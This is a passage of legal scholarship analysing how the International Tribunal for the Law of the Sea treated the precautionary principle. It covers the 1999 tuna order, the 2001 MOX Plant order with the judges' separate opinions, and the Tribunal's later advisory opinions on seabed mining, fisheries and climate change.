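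Recital 75 begins "Considering that the United Kingdom argues", and the rest of it is the British case. The order contains no holding that the precautionary principle was inapplicable. Some readers have nonetheless mistaken the recital for a ruling. *Precautionary approach*, a text on the Turkish legal site Lexpera, cites it as the Tribunal's conclusion that there was no ground for applying the principle, and speculates that urgency had prevailed over precaution.

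### Wolfrum's reasons

Wolfrum, who voted for the order, made the arguments missing from it in a separate opinion intended to add to its reasoning. He gave several reasons why Ireland could not rely on precaution, some stronger than others.

Wolfrum began with the unsettled status of the precautionary principle in customary law. He acknowledged that the principle was part of the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic to which both Ireland and the United Kingdom were parties. That did not help Ireland much, because the Tribunal had held that rights under OSPAR exist separately from rights under UNCLOS. He also wrote that Ireland would fail even if the principle were customary law.

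Wolfrum then remarked that the Tribunal "did not speak of" the principle or approach in the tuna order. This describes the text correctly but does not explain the Tribunal's silence. Wolfrum had been Vice-President in that case and presumably knew more than he wrote. Yet Treves, who sat through the same deliberations, thought the order hinted at a precautionary approach. Wolfrum's remark is compatible with such a hint, which is a good reason not to treat it as a report of what the judges decided among themselves. He made it immediately after expressing doubt about whether the principle or approach was customary law, and it is most naturally read as a warning to Ireland that the tuna order could not resolve that doubt.

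Wolfrum's most technical objection was that a temporary order must not anticipate the final judgment. To protect the Irish Sea, the judges would have had to assess its existing radioactivity, the plant's likely effect on it, and whether that effect prejudiced Ireland's rights. UNCLOS defines pollution partly by its likely harmful effects, so calling the discharges pollution would also have required a view on the evidence. These questions were for the arbitrators, and Wolfrum did not think invoking precaution allowed a court to prejudge them.

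This limit is real, but Wolfrum interpreted it strictly. A court can decide that harm is possible without deciding that it will happen. Sands had pointed to a 1973 order in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) granted New Zealand temporary protection against French nuclear tests. The ICJ said the evidence "did not exclude the possibility" that New Zealand might later prove irreparable damage from fallout. Sands called this precautionary in effect. Whether or not that is the right term, the ICJ had acted on an uncertain risk and left the final question open.

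Wolfrum also feared that relief would become automatic. If an applicant only had to argue "with some plausibility" that its rights or the sea were at risk, nearly any well-drafted request would succeed, and a state could halt its neighbour's project by raising a doubt. This is his best argument against Ireland's version of the principle, which put the whole burden on the United Kingdom to show that there would be no harm. The argument is weaker against a milder version, because a judge could require credible evidence of serious or irreversible damage before giving any weight to uncertainty, and many requests would still fail.

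Wolfrum's concern about automatic relief led him to consider the respondent's rights, which a temporary order must also take into account. The United Kingdom had a finished plant, and BNFL had written that avoiding delay was of "vital commercial importance". He added that the United Kingdom was entitled to take the risk of opening the plant and then losing the arbitration. That argument is reasonable for the financial risk but weak for the risk of pollution, because Ireland would share the consequences of any discharge and had no part in the decision.

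Finally, he distinguished the facts of the tuna case, in which the parties had agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. In the Irish Sea case, they disagreed about both the sea's present state and the plant's effect on it, so the Tribunal would have had to establish the danger itself. Of all his reasons, this one best explains how the same court could cap catches in 1999 and leave a nuclear plant alone in 2001. It also reduces the value of the tuna order as a precedent for precaution.

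The Tribunal did not adopt Wolfrum's reasoning. He wrote that he would have preferred the order to state that, in the circumstances, protecting Ireland's substantive rights or preventing serious harm to the sea lay outside the Tribunal's mandate. His colleagues instead based the order on a lack of urgency, perhaps because they disagreed with him or did not want to go so far. The order leaves more room for precaution in a later case than his opinion does.

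### Székely's answer

In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*, Alberto Székely, a Mexican lawyer whom Ireland had chosen to sit as an extra judge, accused the Tribunal of giving the United Kingdom "the benefit of the doubt" with no basis in law or science. He reasoned that Ireland's evidence had evidently not persuaded the judges, but the United Kingdom had not supported its own assurances either. Given this uncertainty, he argued, they should have responded to Ireland's demand for precaution, which would have led them to suspend the start-up.

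Székely overstated his case when he wrote that the United Kingdom had offered no evidence "of any sort" for its claim of an infinitesimal risk. Goldsmith had quoted the Environment Agency's dose assessment at the hearing, and that was evidence, even if one doubts it or objects that it came from the British side. Székely's complaint that the Tribunal never explained why it found the British case good enough was stronger. He thought this omission breached the Tribunal's duty under the Statute to give reasons.

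He also objected that his colleagues had looked at the plant in isolation. Ireland's central argument was that the plant would intensify activity at a site with a record of accidents and, according to Britain's own nuclear inspectors, without a proper safety culture. This partly answers Wolfrum's contrast with the tuna case. The judges had material about the site that they could use to assess whether Ireland's fears were credible, even though there was no agreement on the condition of the Irish Sea.

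Székely had no good reply to the concern about prejudging the merits. He considered the 1993 environmental statement so empty that its failings alone should have justified an order, and he declared that the United Kingdom had not complied with its duty under UNCLOS to assess the plant's effects. Whether it had complied was one of the questions Ireland had put to the arbitrators. Wolfrum thought a court must not decide such questions in a temporary order, which in this case would have followed two days of hearings. Székely also did not explain how his approach would avoid automatic relief. If unconvincing evidence on both sides is enough to stop a project, an applicant gains from leaving the science unclear.

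Székely is strongest on the order's inconsistencies. The Tribunal found insufficient urgency to delay a start-up on 20 December, yet it ordered consultations "forthwith", with reports due three days before that date. He asked what purpose the timetable served if the date did not matter. He found it equally striking that the Tribunal told the two states to devise measures against pollution when it apparently believed there would be none. Borrowing Shearer's words about the tuna order, he concluded that the measures the Tribunal did prescribe rested on considerations "deriving from a precautionary approach".

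So the judge most disappointed by the result still found some precaution in it. But the inconsistency is smaller than he made it out to be. Consultation burdens a respondent much less than suspension does, so a court can sensibly require less evidence before ordering it. Wolfrum endorsed the same consultations and called them "a matter of prudence and caution", while denying that the precautionary principle had any place in the case, so he at least distinguished the phrase from the principle.

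### The path that "might have been expected"

Seven of the 21 judges felt that the result needed explaining. Their *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* began with the "almost total lack of agreement on the scientific evidence". Given that uncertainty, they wrote, the Tribunal "might have been expected to have followed the path it took" in the tuna case and preserved the existing situation, but "[i]n its wisdom, it did not do so".

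They had nevertheless supported the decision. The United Kingdom had promised no extra transports in the relevant period, and had told the judges that neither the start-up nor the introduction of plutonium was irreversible. Above all, they believed that the two governments had almost completely failed to cooperate, and that an immediate order to cooperate was the most effective remedy. They hoped the talks would produce a common understanding of the science.

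The judges who signed the declaration understood the tuna order as a response to scientific uncertainty, which supports the idea that the Tribunal had been acting on precaution. Wolfrum, however, traced the order to an agreed fact, the depleted stock. Hugo Caminos, one of the signatories, had joined him in 1999 in a short statement endorsing the recital on prudence and caution, but two years later they emphasised different things about the order. Soji Yamamoto, another signatory, had voted against the catch limits in 1999, so his signature cannot mean that he had agreed with the whole order.

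Yet the seven did not mention the precautionary principle, even though both parties had argued about it two weeks earlier. They described the tuna measure neutrally, as one "preserving the existing situation". They accepted that uncertainty did not by itself require such a measure, because assurances and the possibility of reversal could outweigh it. If they had believed that the Tribunal adopted a precautionary rule in 1999, they would probably have explained why the rule did not prevail in 2001. They treated the earlier order as an example that the Tribunal was free not to follow.

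Their reliance on reversibility still fits a precautionary way of thinking quite well, since a judge who worries about irreversible harm will naturally ask whether the step can be undone. But the British statement concerned the plant, and the United Kingdom conceded that decommissioning it would present technical and financial difficulties. Ireland argued that radioactive material, once in the sea, would stay there.

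Anderson (2001), the Tribunal's British member, would have done even less for Ireland. In a separate opinion, he doubted whether the cooperation measures were an appropriate way to preserve the rights Ireland claimed, though he accepted that there was scope for closer contacts. The judges who voted for the unanimous order thus ranged from one who wanted the plant stopped to one who had doubts about ordering consultations.

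### Why the judges may have stayed silent

The omission must have been deliberate in both cases. In 1999 the applicants had made the precautionary principle one of their requests, and in 2001 the Tribunal summarised both sides' arguments about it. This establishes that the judges withheld endorsement, but not why. They may have rejected the principle, failed to agree on it, or thought they could decide without it.

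The last explanation works better for 1999 than for 2001. In the tuna case the Tribunal granted most of what the applicants wanted, and naming the principle would have added little to the catch limits. In the MOX case Ireland had argued that precaution should guide the assessment of urgency, and it lost on urgency. The Tribunal could leave open whether the principle was customary law, but it still had to assess urgency with or without precaution. Recital 81 is too short to show whether the Tribunal took a cautious view of the evidence and still found the next few weeks safe enough, or expected Ireland to show a likelihood of harm in the ordinary way.

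Disagreement among the judges is a plausible motive, and Székely's opinion offers rare evidence that it affected the order. He explained that he had refrained from voting against the order "only to make possible" the consultations. A dissent, he wrote, would have led to those measures being adopted on a basis that he and perhaps other judges would have found unacceptable. He meant an express finding that Ireland faced neither irreparable prejudice nor serious harm before the arbitration. If he was right, at least one gap in the order was needed to secure unanimity. Disagreement could also explain the silence on precaution, but Székely did not claim that it did.

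Shearer charged that the Tribunal had acted as "an agency of diplomacy" in 1999, but he was criticising its mildness towards Japan, not its treatment of precaution. Székely quoted the remark in 2001 and added that the Tribunal "at times" resembled a diplomatic exercise, because he thought it paid too little attention to the documents. Neither of them said that diplomacy had kept the precautionary principle out of an order, although a tribunal anxious to bring governments together might avoid language that one of them rejects.

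The Tribunal may still have had a motive to withhold endorsement. In both cases it sent the parties back to talk to each other and avoided declaring anyone in the wrong. A new and relatively untested court depends on governments to comply with its orders and bring it further cases. One of the two cases was the United Kingdom's first before the Tribunal, as its agent, Michael Wood, told the judges. These concerns could easily make judges reluctant to announce a contested rule, though no judge admitted to them.

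*Precautionary Principle in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (Cho 2009), a one-page note by an American law student, attributes a similar concern to the Tribunal. Cho accepts that the tuna order took a precautionary approach, and argues that the Tribunal then set a "clear threshold" in the MOX case so that overuse would not damage its legitimacy. On this account, the Tribunal limited the principle but did not reject it. The suggestion is sensible, but the MOX order contains no such threshold. Cho writes that Ireland failed to show both urgency and serious potential harm, whereas the Tribunal ruled only on urgency.

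Other scholars are more critical of the courts, or more cautious about what the silence means. VanderZwaag's *The ICJ, ITLOS and the Precautionary Approach* (2013), subtitled "Paltry Progressions, Jurisprudential Jousting", traces much of the confusion about precaution to its many definitions and to arguments over terminology. Having so many versions to choose from gives a court a respectable reason to endorse none. The Cambridge chapter in the volume by Platjouw and Pozdnakova favours reading the tuna order as a broad hint, but cites Wolfrum's remark as a "different view". It also says that the tuna cases laid the cornerstone for precaution in the law of the sea, citing a 2007 speech by Wolfrum, who was by then the Tribunal's president. His 2001 sentence may therefore not reflect his later view of the tuna order.

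The Tribunal's deliberations are secret. It publishes the votes on each operative measure, but no drafts and no votes on individual recitals. Outsiders do not know whether anyone proposed a sentence naming the precautionary principle in 1999 or 2001, or how much support it would have had. In their separate opinions, judges disclosed only what they chose to, and those with the most to say often wanted a different order. Even a recorded vote against naming the principle might not settle the matter, because judges could have voted that way for different reasons. One could have thought the principle was not law, another that it was law but irrelevant to the case, and a third that there was no time to define it properly.

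## The view that caution belongs to every temporary order

One explanation of the tuna order does not depend on the judges' private views of the precautionary principle. A court that gives temporary relief must act before it knows the facts, and its mistakes may be irreversible, so it has reason to be cautious about disputed evidence even if no rule of international law requires states to be. Treves set out this view in his 1999 opinion. Oxman (2013), in *Homage to Judge Tullio Treves*, describes it as an attempt to avoid the larger question of whether international law mandates a precautionary approach.

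### A decline, not a collapse

Treves took a strict view of timing under Article 290(5) and thought it "uncertain and unlikely" that the stock would collapse before the arbitrators could act. If collapse had been the only harm that counted, Australia and New Zealand would have lost.

He therefore argued that the long decline itself made the matter urgent. Each step in it could count as "serious harm" because it brought collapse closer, so a few months of overfishing could justify an order even if they were not disastrous on their own.

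This reasoning works only if the stock was still declining, and the scientists disagreed about that. Nobody disputed the long deterioration, but the stock might have improved recently, leaving no decline to stop. Treves concluded that the judges had to assess urgency "in the light of prudence and caution", which meant acting on the possibility that the decline was continuing. He thought the case for urgency failed without this step.

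Treves then explained why the step needed no rule of customary law. Provisional measures are meant to keep the facts from changing before the arbitrators decide, and he regarded a precautionary approach as "a logical consequence" of that purpose. In a fisheries case, a court that insisted on proof of continuing decline might get it only when too few fish were left for the final decision to protect.

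Treves added that provisional measures are called *misure cautelari* in Italian and *medidas cautelares* in Portuguese and Spanish, and that Spanish also uses *medidas precautorias*. This is weak evidence, because the Tribunal works in English and French, and neither "provisional measures" nor *mesures conservatoires* contains a word for caution. But the French term fits his main argument, since it refers to conserving something until the case is over.

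Treves also cited the Fish Stocks Agreement, which allows courts to order temporary measures "to prevent damage to the stocks in question". The damage need not be serious, so the threshold is lower than in UNCLOS. He used the agreement only to show how the law was developing, and his argument from the purpose of temporary relief does not depend on it.

### Who has to be cautious

Treves's view depends on distinguishing the caution of judges from the caution of the states before them. Judges are cautious when they treat credible but disputed evidence of harm as enough for a temporary order, while fishing states are cautious when they catch less than they believe the stock can bear.

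A court's caution and a state's duty to be cautious need different legal foundations. Article 290 already lets a court prescribe the measures it considers appropriate, so judges can be cautious within that power. A state has to be cautious only if a treaty, a customary rule or a court order obliges it to be. Japan's denial that the precautionary principle was customary law was therefore a good defence against a duty on Japan, but it had little bearing on how much proof a judge should require for a temporary order.

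Judicial caution also does not last as long as a general duty to fish cautiously. When the arbitrators revoked the tuna measures in 2000, the Tribunal's cautious assessment of the evidence had no further effect on Japan, whereas such a duty would have survived.

ITLOS addressed the words "prudence and caution" to the three states and did not use them in its own finding of urgency, which is a difficulty for this view. Treves recognized this and also noted that, in recital 77, "serious harm" is something for the parties to prevent, not the test for granting measures.

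So the view explains the catch limits better than it explains the phrase "prudence and caution". Treves's opinion justifies caution by a court. He thought that caution by the parties was "of course" necessary as well, but he did not say what obliged them to exercise it. He could have based their duty on the need to keep the facts unchanged until the final decision, since restraint by the fishing states would help do that.

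Laing, like Treves, confined the precautionary approach to provisional measures, and their views were closer than their different conclusions suggest. Laing believed that the Tribunal had adopted the approach, while Treves believed that the Tribunal needed it but had not said so.

### Vukas and the calendar

Vukas dissented because he thought no order was needed before the arbitrators took over. Japan's 1999 programme was about to end, so an order to stop it could save only "a hundred tonnes or so". Japan had told the judges that the world catch was about 16,500 tonnes a year.

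The parties had already appointed two of the five arbitrators, and Vukas expected the full panel to be in place before the end of 1999. The evidence had not convinced him that the months until then were decisive for the survival of the stock. On his timetable, the panel could also have dealt with the programmes Japan planned for 2000 and 2001.

He also pointed out that none of the fishing countries, including Australia and New Zealand, intended to reduce its regular catch in the rest of 1999, and he doubted that governments would carry on as before in a real emergency. This was awkward for the applicants, but it is weak evidence about the state of the stock. A government can believe that a stock is in danger and still refuse to cut its catch alone, especially when other countries may take what it leaves.

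Vukas's argument about timing is stronger. If only harm done before the arbitrators can act is relevant, and the harm to be avoided is a collapse, there was no urgency, as Treves practically conceded. The majority therefore needed a reason to look further ahead. Laing gave one when he agreed with Australia's counsel that the activity causing the harm must be imminent, but the harm itself need not be. Treves gave another in his account of the trend. The Tribunal gave no reason of its own, and Churchill (2000), in *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*, notes that Kwiatkowska found its treatment of urgency "disquieting".

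### A thousand tonnes a month

The period a court considers can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fish stock weighs 100,000 tonnes, and biologists agree that below 80,000 tonnes it could no longer reliably replace itself. One state's fishing may be reducing the stock by 1,000 tonnes a month. An arbitral tribunal will be formed in four months and will give its final decision in twenty-four.

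If the court counts only the four months of waiting, the stock loses at most 4,000 tonnes. That leaves at least 96,000 tonnes, well above the danger line, so the request fails. If the court counts the full twenty-four months, the stock reaches the danger line after twenty months and falls to 76,000 tonnes by the end, a loss of 24,000.

Suppose the evidence equally supports this decline and a recovery of 500 tonnes a month, which would bring the stock to 112,000 tonnes by the final decision. The result then also depends on how the court treats doubt.

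| Period counted | Court requires decline to be more likely than recovery | Court acts on a credible risk of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | No order | No order (96,000 tonnes at worst) |
| Twenty-four months | No order | Order (76,000 tonnes at worst) |

The applicant wins only if the court considers the whole trend and acts on a credible risk. Treves therefore needed both steps in the tuna case. Considering the whole trend made the harm large enough to matter, and caution justified acting on it without proof.

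But counting all twenty-four months overstates the harm from a refusal by ITLOS, because the arbitrators can still stop the fishing in month four, when the stock is at 96,000 tonnes. The refusal would then lead to the loss of 4,000 tonnes, not 24,000, and the stock would never reach the danger line. Treves would answer that losing those 4,000 tonnes is itself serious harm, because they are part of the decline. That is convincing if the stock starts at 83,000 tonnes, since it would then reach the line in three months, but much less so if it starts at 100,000.

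How much each step matters therefore depends on how close the stock is to the danger line. The parties agreed in 1999 that the tuna stock was depleted, which supports Treves's argument more than he acknowledged. But he set no minimum size for a harmful step, so his reasoning, taken literally, would make every small loss in any long decline urgent.

The judges also differed about how long an order under paragraph 5 can last, which affects how far ahead a court may reasonably look. Treves thought such measures could last until the final judgment unless the arbitrators changed them. Laing thought they ended with the arbitrators' first relevant decision. In 2001 Mensah took the narrowest view, that the Tribunal could prescribe measures only for the period before the arbitral tribunal was formed. That is hard to reconcile with the tuna order, which he had signed as President and which applied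 "pending a decision of the arbitral tribunal".

### The missing months in the MOX case

Mensah's opinion in the MOX case is the clearest statement of the short-period approach. He asked whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that serious harm, or irreparable prejudice to a party's rights, might occur before the arbitral tribunal was formed, which he expected by the spring of 2002. This test requires only a fairly low probability of harm or prejudice, but within a short period. He found that starting up the plant would not by itself create such a possibility.

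His test is flexible enough to cover harm whose full effects come later. The Tribunal could act against a discharge in January that would foreseeably contaminate fish the following year. In the invented fishery, crossing the danger line in month twenty would matter if fishing in the first four months made it unavoidable, but not if the arbitrators could still prevent it.

Mensah also stressed that a refusal means only that the applicant has not shown enough to justify using an exceptional power during a short period, not that the Tribunal has found the activity safe. He thought the arbitrators could still order the plant's decommissioning, so the United Kingdom was taking the greater risk by going ahead.

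He applied the same reasoning to Ireland's rights to consultation and a proper environmental assessment, which he thought the arbitrators could still enforce. By his own test, even the order to consult was therefore unnecessary, but he joined the unanimous vote for it. He regretted that the Tribunal had not dealt with this point.

For Mensah, judicial caution meant "considerable self-discipline" to keep the court from exceeding its powers. He thought that when experts disagreed widely, the Tribunal should be especially careful to consider only the short period it was responsible for and leave the larger scientific question to the arbitrators. In 1999, Treves had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from disagreement among scientists, because his caution was meant to guard against harm to the fish.

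In his opinion on the 2001 MOX order, Treves nevertheless agreed with the result but regretted that the Tribunal had not explained it better. His own explanation was that the parties' scientific arguments had not focused closely enough on the few months before the arbitrators could act. The judges needed to know whether starting the plant could significantly increase radioactivity in the Irish Sea in that time, or create a risk of such an increase. He thought the evidence on this was too slight even to discuss whether it was conclusive.

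This explanation adds a limit to his 1999 argument. Caution can help an applicant whose evidence is relevant but inconclusive, as it was in the tuna case, where experts disagreed about a stock they had studied for years. But it cannot replace evidence on the question the court has to decide. The limit partly answers Wolfrum's worry that relief would become automatic, since a plausible fear would not be enough to obtain it.

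### Does the view explain both results?

With that limit, Treves's view is consistent with both orders, but less so than it appears, because he assessed harm over different periods. He judged the tuna fishing by its contribution to a decline lasting years, but wanted evidence that the MOX plant could make a significant difference within months. Ireland could have used his reasoning about the tuna, since it described the Irish Sea as already heavily polluted and said that radioactive material would stay there. Each new discharge would therefore also add to a cumulative harm.

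Treves could reply that catching a fish plainly removes it from the stock, while Ireland still had to show that this plant would add a significant amount of radioactivity to the sea. The British dose figures suggested the addition would be tiny. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns the size of each step, and his tuna opinion set no minimum size.

His appeal to keeping the facts unchanged is also less decisive than it seems. The MOX plant had not started operating when the Tribunal made its order, so the simplest way to preserve the situation was to keep the plant closed. Székely wanted that, and thought the uncertainty was a reason for it. In the tuna case, the Tribunal preserved the agreed quotas, but Churchill points out that it had no evidence that the old total catch would prevent a further decrease in the stock. If the case was urgent because the stock was declining, it was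 odd to order a measure that might not stop the decline.

Caution does not always favour the applicant. In an article on the Tribunal's provisional measures, Mensah (2002) recalls an objection from the 1970s dispute over fishing off Iceland, that freezing the existing situation might cause irreparable harm to the Icelandic nation. A court that wants to be cautious must still decide whose loss to guard against. Article 290 helps by making serious harm to the marine environment a separate ground for an order, but it does not specify how judges should weigh a small chance of such harm against the certain cost of stopping a finished factory.

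The general maxim that "courts should be cautious" could excuse almost any result. Treves's version is more demanding because it requires a serious harm, an activity that adds to it, and evidence about the right period. An applicant can fail to meet these conditions, as Ireland did in Treves's opinion. But they are still one judge's conditions, and he stated the evidence requirement only after the second case showed the need for it.

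The Tribunal could have adopted a similar view in 2001, when Ireland made an argument about precaution and urgency very close to what Treves had proposed two years earlier. ITLOS neither accepted nor rejected it. It defined urgency by whether harmful action was "likely to be taken" before the arbitrators were in place. The start-up of the MOX plant was nearly certain, so the dispute was over whether it would do serious harm, and the definition sets no standard of proof for that. Anderson, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, agreed that there was no urgency, but he too thought the Tribunal's findings on rights and serious harm did not go far enough.

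The phrase "prudence and caution" remains the hardest thing to explain on this view. In 2001, as in 1999, the Tribunal applied it to the states, this time as the reason they had to exchange information. Treves was unsure whether a precautionary approach suited such procedural rights. He suggested instead that consulting and sharing information help a state meet its general duty of due diligence when its activities may affect the environment. States have that duty even when no one has asked a court for a temporary order.

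## How later advisory opinions read the phrase

In February 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, with Treves presiding, connected precaution with due diligence in a case about mining, and traced the connection back to the tuna order. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) answers three questions about "the Area", the UNCLOS name for the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. Courts have relied on a few of the opinion's paragraphs since.

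### Nauru's question about liability

Nauru, a small Pacific state, had sponsored a company that wanted to explore the Area for polymetallic nodules, metal-bearing lumps on the ocean floor. Nauru could not afford to mine there itself, and it feared that an accident would leave it owing far more than it could pay. It argued that a state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, while a sponsor of seabed mining might lose "more than it actually has". In March 2010 it proposed that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in the Area, ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. The Authority's Council agreed, but replaced Nauru's specific questions with three more abstract ones.

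Much of the answer depended on a sponsoring state's "responsibility to ensure" under UNCLOS that its company follows the rules. The Chamber interpreted this as a duty of due diligence. The state has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" (paragraph 110). It does not have to guarantee compliance, so it is not liable every time the company breaks a rule.

The effort required varies with scientific knowledge and the danger of the activity. The Chamber considered prospecting generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than extraction, and it called for a stricter standard for riskier work (paragraph 117).

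### The mining regulations and the wider duty

The Chamber gave precaution two legal bases. The stronger one is the Authority's regulations on nodules and on polymetallic sulphides, another kind of seabed mineral deposit. Both sets provide that sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach, as reflected in Principle 15" of the Rio Declaration. The Chamber held that this provision turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation (paragraph 127).

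It also kept the limits of Principle 15. The regulations covered only prospecting and exploration for those two kinds of mineral, but the Chamber expected the Authority to repeat or develop the approach when it regulated extraction. This part of the opinion has little bearing on the tuna dispute, because no comparable regulation bound Japan in 1999.

The sulphides regulations also require mining companies to apply precaution, through a standard clause in their contracts. The Chamber noted that the French text of this clause uses "principle" where the English has "approach", but it drew no conclusion from the difference, evidently because the judges thought it mattered little.

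In paragraph 131 the Chamber called the precautionary approach "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence of sponsoring States", which applies even where the regulations do not. A sponsoring state breaches this obligation if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the evidence about an activity's possible harm is insufficient. The standard contract for nodules, for example, did not mention precaution, but the Chamber held that a sponsoring state must still use its domestic law to make companies adopt the approach (paragraph 134).

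This general duty differs somewhat from Principle 15. It applies to plausible risks and does not expressly require that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible, and paragraph 131 does not mention cost. But it requires only "appropriate" measures, which leaves room to consider cost and whether the damage would be serious or irreversible.

Suppose a sponsoring state's scientists warn that sediment from a mining vehicle might smother animals many kilometres away, though nobody has measured how far the sediment drifts. If the state does nothing about the warning, it has disregarded a plausible risk. It has probably done enough if it makes the company measure the drift in a small trial before continuing, and paragraph 131 would not automatically require it to forbid the trial.

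Wolfrum, one of the eleven judges, had warned in 2001 against granting temporary relief on a merely plausible risk. Ten years later he supported an opinion in which plausible indications of risk are enough to trigger a state's duty. The two positions are compatible because a low threshold is much easier to accept when it requires a government to address a risk than when it allows a court to stop a project.

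### What the Chamber wrote about 1999

In paragraph 132, the Chamber wrote that the link between due diligence and the precautionary approach "is implicit in the Tribunal's Order of 27 August 1999", the tuna order. In support, it quoted from recitals 77, 79 and 80 of that order, on caution, scientific uncertainty and urgency.

In paragraph 132, the Chamber found only an implied link between two ideas, neither of which the Tribunal had named in its own reasoning. The Chamber did not write that the Tribunal had applied the precautionary principle in 1999 or had considered it customary law. Someone who believes that the judges deliberately withheld endorsement of the principle could therefore accept the paragraph without much difficulty.

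The Chamber did not explain why it connected caution with diligence, but the wording of recital 77 suggests a reason. The parties were to act with prudence and caution "to ensure" that conservation measures were taken. Earlier in the 2011 opinion, the Chamber had said that treaties often use "to ensure" for duties of effort, where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every failure (paragraph 112). On that reading, prudence and caution describe how a diligent state goes about conserving fish.

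Due diligence is a duty of states, so it can explain why the Tribunal, in recital 77, expected the fishing states to be cautious. Treves left this unexplained in 1999, when he justified caution only by judges. He had already moved towards the due diligence explanation in his 2001 opinion.

The Chamber read recitals 77 and 80 together without distinguishing between them. This reading has difficulties, because the word "should" in recital 77 fits poorly with a binding duty, and recital 80 concerns the Tribunal's own decision, not the conduct of states.

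It also misquoted recital 77 slightly, omitting "effective" before "conservation measures", and ended the quotation before the reference to preventing serious harm to the stock. That reference would have supported its argument, since due diligence in this setting means trying to prevent harm.

### Can a later bench say what an earlier one meant?

Five of the eleven judges in 2011 had also decided the tuna case: Treves, Wolfrum, Marotta Rangel, Nelson and Chandrasekhara Rao. All five had voted for every measure in the 1999 order. The Chamber's 2011 opinion was unanimous, as the Tribunal announced in its press release, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). The American Society of International Law's commentary, *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, contrasts this unanimity with the many separate and dissenting opinions in the Tribunal's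 earlier cases.

Wolfrum's vote is the most interesting of the five because he remarked in 2001 that the Tribunal "did not speak of" precaution in the tuna order. If he had understood the order as a rejection of precaution, he would have had good reason to object to paragraph 132. His vote suggests that he saw no conflict between the two statements.

But those five judges were fewer than a quarter of the twenty-two who decided the tuna case, and Laing, Shearer and Vukas were not on the 2011 bench. A unanimous vote on a 242-paragraph opinion also does not show that each judge would have written every paragraph. The Chamber did not need its remark about the tuna case to answer the questions about sponsorship, and a judge concerned mainly with liability for mining accidents could easily have let it pass.

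The Chamber also heard little from the states that had been parties to the order. Australia filed a written statement, but Japan and New Zealand did not, and none of the three spoke at the hearing. The Chamber had invited every state that had joined UNCLOS, including Japan, but Japan had little reason to expect it to interpret the tuna order in a case about seabed mining. The Tribunal's Statute has a separate procedure that lets a party ask the Tribunal to interpret a decision whose meaning is disputed. No party had much reason to use it once the arbitrators had revoked the tuna measures.

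The Chamber could not establish what the 1999 judges had in mind, and it did not claim to. It gave no account of their deliberations, and it used "implicit" to describe something it found in the text. The only evidence paragraph 132 adds about the judges' intentions is that five of them later found the reading acceptable.

Since the Chamber's 2011 opinion, lawyers can fairly cite the tuna order for a link between precaution and due diligence, although the opinion is not binding. Courts often draw from an earlier decision a rule that its judges did not state, and lawyers then rely on the later reading. An interpretation that eleven judges of the same Tribunal adopted unanimously carries more weight for this purpose than one judge's separate opinion from 1999.

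Golitsyn also sat in the Chamber, and his 2014 speech went further than the text he had supported by equating prudence and caution with a precautionary approach.

### The 2015 fisheries opinion

On 2 April 2015 the full Tribunal gave an advisory opinion to the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, an organisation of West African coastal states. It advised that the commission's members must base conservation measures on the best scientific evidence available to them, and must apply the precautionary approach when that evidence is insufficient. The Tribunal took this duty from a fisheries convention among those states and did not declare a customary rule that would bind other states.

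UNCLOS requires states to cooperate over highly migratory fish such as tuna, and to "seek to agree" on measures for stocks that they share. In the opinion, the Tribunal called both due diligence obligations. All the states concerned must consult in good faith and make a substantial effort to adopt effective measures. They do not have to reach agreement, but a government that attends meetings with no intention of agreeing therefore breaches its duty. In 1999 the Tribunal had told the states in the tuna dispute only that they "should" resume negotiations.

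### The 2024 climate opinion

The Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law then asked the Tribunal what UNCLOS requires of states in response to climate change. In its unanimous opinion of 21 May 2024, ITLOS (2024) held that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of marine pollution and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. This is a duty of due diligence, and the Tribunal considered the standard stringent because the risk is high.

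In paragraph 213 the Tribunal wrote that "scientific certainty is not required" when states determine which measures are necessary, and that without such certainty they "must apply the precautionary approach". It acknowledged that UNCLOS does not mention the approach, but found it "implicit in the very notion of pollution of the marine environment", because that notion includes potential harm. In 2001 Wolfrum had treated the same definition as a reason for judicial restraint.

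*Stringent due diligence duties of cooperation and assistance to climate vulnerable states*, a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new reading of "pollution" and criticises the Tribunal for stating that science is not the only relevant factor without naming the others. The criticism is a little unfair, because the Tribunal had named international rules and each state's means and capabilities a few paragraphs earlier.

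In paragraph 242 the Tribunal made the 2011 formula more demanding. Under that formula a state failed in its duty by disregarding a risk, but now it also fails if it does not "adequately account for" the risk, even when the evidence about the probability and severity of harm is insufficient. The Tribunal did not repeat the 2011 requirement of plausible indications. Paragraph 239 makes the required diligence depend on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a remote and minor risk would require very little diligence, even though paragraph 242 might seem to cover any imaginable danger when read alone.

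The opinion also supports Laing's argument that the fishing articles of UNCLOS reflect a precautionary approach. In paragraph 418, ITLOS considered Article 61, which concerns fish in a state's own exclusive economic zone. It wrote that conservation informed by the best available science and the effects of climate change "entails the application of the precautionary approach". It added that Article 119, on the high seas, imposes substantially the same duty.

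The passage makes Laing's interpretation of the treaty look much stronger than it did in 1999, although it does not show what the other judges thought then. It also does not settle every dispute about overfishing, because the Tribunal was discussing fish stocks threatened by climate change. The Tribunal cited the tuna order in this part of the opinion to support the proposition that conserving fish is part of protecting the marine environment, but it did not use the words "prudence and caution" there.

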